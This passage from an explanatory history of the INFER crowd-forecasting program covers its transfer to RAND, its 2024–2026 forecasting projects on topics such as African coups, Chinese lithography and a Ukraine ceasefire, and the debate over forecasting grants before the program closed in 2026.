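In May 2023, three researchers at MITRE, a nonprofit that works with the government through federally funded research centers, warned in *Improving Intelligence Analysis* that forecasting sites can drift toward "narrow and artificial" questions (Stratman, Patel and Scannell, 2023). Because forecasters need feedback and scores, organizers want questions that will soon have indisputable answers, but such questions may be of little use to people who do intelligence work. One of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed had made the same complaint about earlier programs. INFER's method was supposed to correct this weakness.

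The researchers urged intelligence agencies to adopt crowd forecasting and thought the main barriers were cultural. They also considered the conflict between convenient and relevant questions unsolved.

Issue decomposition addresses the conflict by starting with an office's concern and breaking it down into questions that a crowd can answer. In the armed groups case, government specialists helped choose what to watch. This method is better than picking questions because they are easy to score, and it gives each question a stated purpose. Questions could still be only remotely connected to the office's concern. One batch on synthetic biology in the energy sector covered "alternative fuels, impossible foods and thermoplastics", according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Blog*.

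Decomposition does less to make the individual questions useful, because each one still needs a clear, public answer. INFER's *Will Iran agree to limit uranium enrichment to 5% or less* (2023) excluded reports of secret or unconfirmed agreements. Fair scoring required this rule, but a secret agreement might be exactly what an intelligence office wanted to know about.

Questions with clear thresholds can also miss gradual change. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *By 31 December 2024, will uranium enriched to 90% or more be discovered* (2023) asked whether international inspectors would find weapon-grade uranium in Iran. They had already found particles enriched to 83.7%, and by August 2023 Iran had an estimated 121.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Iran could have greatly enlarged that stockpile, and come much closer to a bomb, without changing the answer. The crowd's final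 forecast of 0% was correct, but an official would have learned little from it about that danger.

Decomposition only partly answers the MITRE criticism. It makes the questions more relevant, but the answers are useful to an office only if somebody can explain what they imply for the larger issue. INFER left that explanation to judgment and did not publish a test of how well this worked. Such a test would have checked, over many issues, whether events moved in the direction the snapshot reports had indicated.

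## The move to RAND and the end of the program, 2024 to 2026

After RAND took over in February 2024, the program worked mostly with RAND's own researchers, who planned to use its forecasts in studies and commentaries for policymakers. At least one government office still received forecasts directly. The program closed in 2026 without a public explanation.

### From ARLIS to RAND

RAND took over ARLIS's role, and Cultivate Labs kept running the software. RAND relaunched the program in September 2024, and its staff began forecasting alongside the public, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND’s 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). The RAND Forecasting Initiative did not explain in its transfer notice why the program had moved.

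Open Philanthropy, which had funded the ARLIS platforms in 2021, also supported the new version. In August 2024 it gave RAND $3.4 million over two years, to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, Matheny put the money toward a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff, intended to inform RAND's work. ARLIS had wanted federal employees to forecast on their own site, but this grant funded a platform at an organization that advises them.

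RAND (2025) later described the initiative as a "methods center" within its Global and Emerging Risks division. That meant it supplied a research technique to other teams and also ran a public site.

Under ARLIS, INFER had sent its reports straight to government offices. At RAND, a forecast often went first to a research team, which might use it in a study that officials might read. The researchers knew their subjects and already had government clients, so they were well placed to explain what a probability meant for a larger policy question. But the extra step made uptake harder to trace, because officials could act on a study without seeing the forecast behind it, or never read the study at all.

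### The projects of 2024

In 2024 people from 66 countries made 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions. The initiative also hired six of its best forecasters as "adjuncts" to help RAND analysts use forecasts in their research. In December it described four projects for which it had already collected forecasts:

| Project | What the crowd forecast | Planned use | Use reported by December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
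| Russian disinformation | Russia's influence on Germany, especially its 2025 elections | Better defenses against disinformation | RAND researchers had received a one-year outlook |
| Chinese lithography | Whether China would make two kinds of advanced chipmaking machine | Policy proposals on US leadership in AI | RAND researchers were comparing the forecasts with those of RAND analysts |
| African security | Coups, foreign bases and Russian deployments | Commentaries for policymakers and government analysts | None |
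| Global security | Economic crises, conflict in the seas near China, Chinese AI, and Syria | Greater awareness of unlikely but serious events | An unnamed US government stakeholder had received the forecasts for a "broader effort" |

A fifth project, on pandemics caused by human engineering, was due to post its first questions in 2025.

The German project mattered to RAND's researchers because a shift in German opinion could affect Europe's response to the war in Ukraine. In its review, the initiative did not report any of the forecasts or identify a defense against disinformation that resulted from them.

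Only the global security project had a government office as its direct customer. The initiative wrote that the forecasts "are being used" to understand the likelihood of rare events with severe consequences. The statement does not identify the office, a briefing that included the forecasts or a decision that they affected.

Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check. If the crowd gives 100 events a 3% chance each and the true chance is 1%, about one will happen instead of the expected three, and luck could easily explain the difference. Chris Adams, a RAND analyst who did well in one of the initiative's tournaments, thought questions about extremely unlikely events often had little practical value. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, he suggested asking how many drones people would register in the United States rather than whether there would be a drone strike. A registration forecast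 would help a researcher who studies trends, but an office worried about a particular attack may still want to know its probability.

### Coups in Africa

The African project's questions included whether China would build another military base on the continent and whether Russia's Wagner Group or Africa Corps would deploy to more countries. Marie Jones, the initiative's co-director, also worked on RAND's Africa research. She planned to use the forecasts in commentaries on RAND's website, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Helping RAND Researchers Bring Focus to Africa’s Security Issues* (2024). RAND had published pieces on Congo, Haiti and Sudan earlier that year, before the forecasts were available.

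One question was whether there would be a successful coup in Africa within six months. In October 2025 an elite military unit seized power in Madagascar. The crowd's final forecast had been 28%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d’état in Africa* (2025).

One coup does not show that the 28% forecast was wrong, but the forecast was low compared with the recent rate of coups. The background to the question listed nine coups from 2020 to 2023. Even including the 15 coup-free months before this round of forecasting opened in April 2025, that is an average of 0.86 coups every six months. If coups happened at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in six months would be 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58%.

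The forecasters probably gave more weight to the recent lull, which was reasonable. But the forecast depended heavily on that choice, and an official who saw only the number would not have known this.

### Chinese lithography and the Delphi comparison

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, and US export controls restrict China's access to the advanced ones. Ying Yi Dang, a technology fellow at RAND, wanted to know whether China could make its own. She helped the RAND Forecasting Initiative write two questions:

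- Would a Chinese organization produce a deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machine that could process at least 140 wafers an hour before 2026?
- Would one produce or sell an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the kind needed for more advanced chips, that could process at least 90 wafers an hour before 2030?

The crowd could forecast until the end of November 2024. The initiative said it would not score the answers because its stakeholder was interested in a longer period.

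In May 2026, RAND published *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap*, which compared the crowd with a Delphi group, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. The two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, and the Delphi group was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the report (2026).

This is weak evidence that the Delphi method is better, because a small lead on a single settled question could easily be luck. When the report came out, only the DUV deadline had passed, and nobody could know yet whether China would have an EUV machine before 2030.

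The report shows that the forecasts reached a published RAND study. No other 2024 project is known to have got that far. Dang had hoped the forecasts would also inform US policy proposals. ThinkTankWeekly described the study as relevant to export controls but did not mention any policy change.

In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, made its own forecast, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. The group called the initiative's forecasts useful but sensitive to wording, and said they lacked detailed reasoning and data. The two questions above illustrate the wording problem because neither makes clear whether a single working prototype would count. China could build a prototype years before it could supply its chip factories with machines.

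### Forecasts of a ceasefire in Ukraine

In March 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative worked with Metaculus, a forecasting site with a global membership, and Glimt, a site run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, to post two questions about a ceasefire in Ukraine. The first was when a ceasefire or peace agreement would take effect.

| Site | Forecasters | Chance of no ceasefire before 2026, on March 31 | Same forecast on May 8 |
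|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 77 | 61% | 72% |
| Glimt | 1,608 | 56% | 60% |
| Metaculus | 47 | 26% | 47% |

No ceasefire took effect in 2025, so RAND's crowd was closest on both dates. The second question asked how long a 2025 ceasefire would last, so it could not test anyone's accuracy. The one remaining question cannot show which crowd was generally better. RAND's crowd also had a larger share of "Pro" forecasters across the two questions, 27% compared with 8% for Metaculus.

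This exchange was more informative than INFER's earlier one with Cosmic Bazaar because the initiative published each crowd's probabilities and some of the reasons for the differences. Forecasters on RAND's site and on Glimt stressed Russia's resistance to a lasting peace and Ukraine's lack of trust in Russia. The initiative planned to look for warning signs relevant to policymakers, but it did not name an office that had asked for them.

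### How RAND's own staff used the program

The initiative also trained RAND analysts to forecast. Joseph Matveyenko had the best accuracy score from May to September in the same tournament as Adams. In his interview with RAND, he said he had not yet used the initiative's forecasts directly in his research. He had used similar methods, such as breaking a question into parts, and thought they made research more rigorous even when the probabilities were imperfect.

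He was only one analyst, and others may have used the forecasts more. But his experience suggests that the program could improve how researchers worked even if its forecasts didn't appear in their studies.

### Proposals to bring forecasts into intelligence work

The program's supporters still wanted the intelligence agencies to use crowd forecasts themselves. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo for the administration that took office in January 2025, proposed that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence "resume" its work on crowd forecasting. It suggested that the RAND Forecasting Initiative or a center at MITRE could develop a pilot.

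The word "resume" implies that the office had stopped. The federation did not mention the new platform that Muir had announced for the National Intelligence Council in 2021. It did write that earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis had "fallen flat", largely because of internal politics.

The federation wanted the officials who would use the forecasts to help write the questions, much as INFER had tried to do. It also wanted regular intelligence briefings to include forecasts and policymakers to have a simple, formal way to request them. Its most useful proposal was to review how forecasts had influenced decisions and what happened afterward. INFER never published such a review, and without one even the people running a program may not know whether it is working.

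The federation presented crowd forecasting as an addition to ordinary analysis rather than a replacement. RAND took the same position in May 2026, when it published *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026). Intelligence analysts already use structured techniques such as scenario planning and red teaming, in which a group argues from an adversary's point of view. Stebbins and colleagues wanted to add probabilities and carefully worded questions to these techniques.

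RAND and Metaculus developed a version of this idea that was similar to INFER's issue decomposition but gave more attention to how the crowd's forecasts would be used. Planners would use them to update their scenarios and brief policymakers in time for their regular planning.

An analyst is more likely to accept a forecast that supports a familiar method than one that competes with it. But this approach gives analysts no career incentive to use forecasts, and many of the officials Samotin and colleagues interviewed had considered that lack of incentive the main problem. The federation's plan to include forecasts in briefings would have done more to address it, but the plan needed support from senior officials.

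### The dispute over forecasting grants

Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026. It continued to make some forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI.

That spring, a forecaster who posts as Marcus published *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Marcus, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, estimated that donors associated with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Other causes could point to results such as fewer malaria deaths, but Marcus saw few cases in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Marcus also thought that donors paid for too many platforms and too few forecasts on important questions. The post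 did not discuss INFER or RAND.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, replied that forecasts had informed some important decisions but that many of the details were confidential. The institute shared case studies with its funders instead. The chief executive compared forecasting to think-tank research, whose effects are also hard to measure. Another commenter answered that saying forecasts had informed a policy was not enough, and that grant recipients should have to prove their impact.

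Adam Siegel of Cultivate Labs defended the attempt to influence government. He wrote that a forecasting company needs former senior officials just to get meetings with people who control budgets, and that even when an agency agrees, contracting takes months and can fail. An $8 million grant "sounds like a lot", he wrote, until you work out the cost of making forecasts part of a federal agency's routine. He did not name the grant, but ARLIS received one of that size in 2021.

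Siegel largely accepted that forecasts had not changed decisions, but he blamed the organizations receiving them. His companies had worked with more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. He wrote that clients canceled because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because of poor software or inaccurate forecasts. Acting on a forecast could force a leader to admit a mistake or give up some control. Siegel wanted donors to spend less on accuracy and new platforms, and more on getting leaders to use forecasts, for example by having them agree in advance how a given forecast would change a decision.

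Siegel has a direct interest in the dispute. Cultivate Labs has worked on several projects funded by the same donors, including INFER. It has also moved toward presenting forecasts as part of a broader analysis, as he recommended. His evidence comes from his own companies' records, and clients may be reluctant to tell a supplier that its product was poor. Low participation could also mean that employees did not find the software useful.

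His account of the obstacles is still believable, because officials had described similar ones before INFER began. But it explains past failures better than it justifies more grants. If leaders have strong reasons to ignore forecasts, donors need evidence that someone can change those reasons. Marcus's case also has a weakness, at least for government work, because agencies may use forecasts without saying so publicly.

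### The closure

By August 1, 2026, a read-only archive had replaced the forecasting site. The RAND Forecasting Initiative announced on the archive that the program had ended but gave no reason. Open Philanthropy's two-year grant was due to run out at about the same time, and the Forecasting Fund had closed in March, but no public statement connects either event to the program's end.

The archive gives these totals:

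| Measure | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts | 200,901 |
| Written rationales | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |
| Seasons | 7 |

These figures include more than INFER's work. The RAND Forecasting Initiative dated its first season to 2020, when the site was still called Foretell, so the seven seasons probably run from 2020 to 2026. One archived question, about semiconductor equipment sales to China, opened in December 2020 (RAND Forecasting Initiative).

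Forecasters wrote roughly nine rationales for every ten forecasts, leaving an unusually large record of the reasoning behind a crowd's estimates. But the archive's list of preserved material includes only the leaderboards and the scored questions, with the crowd's forecasts over time, and not the rationales or the reports sent to government offices.
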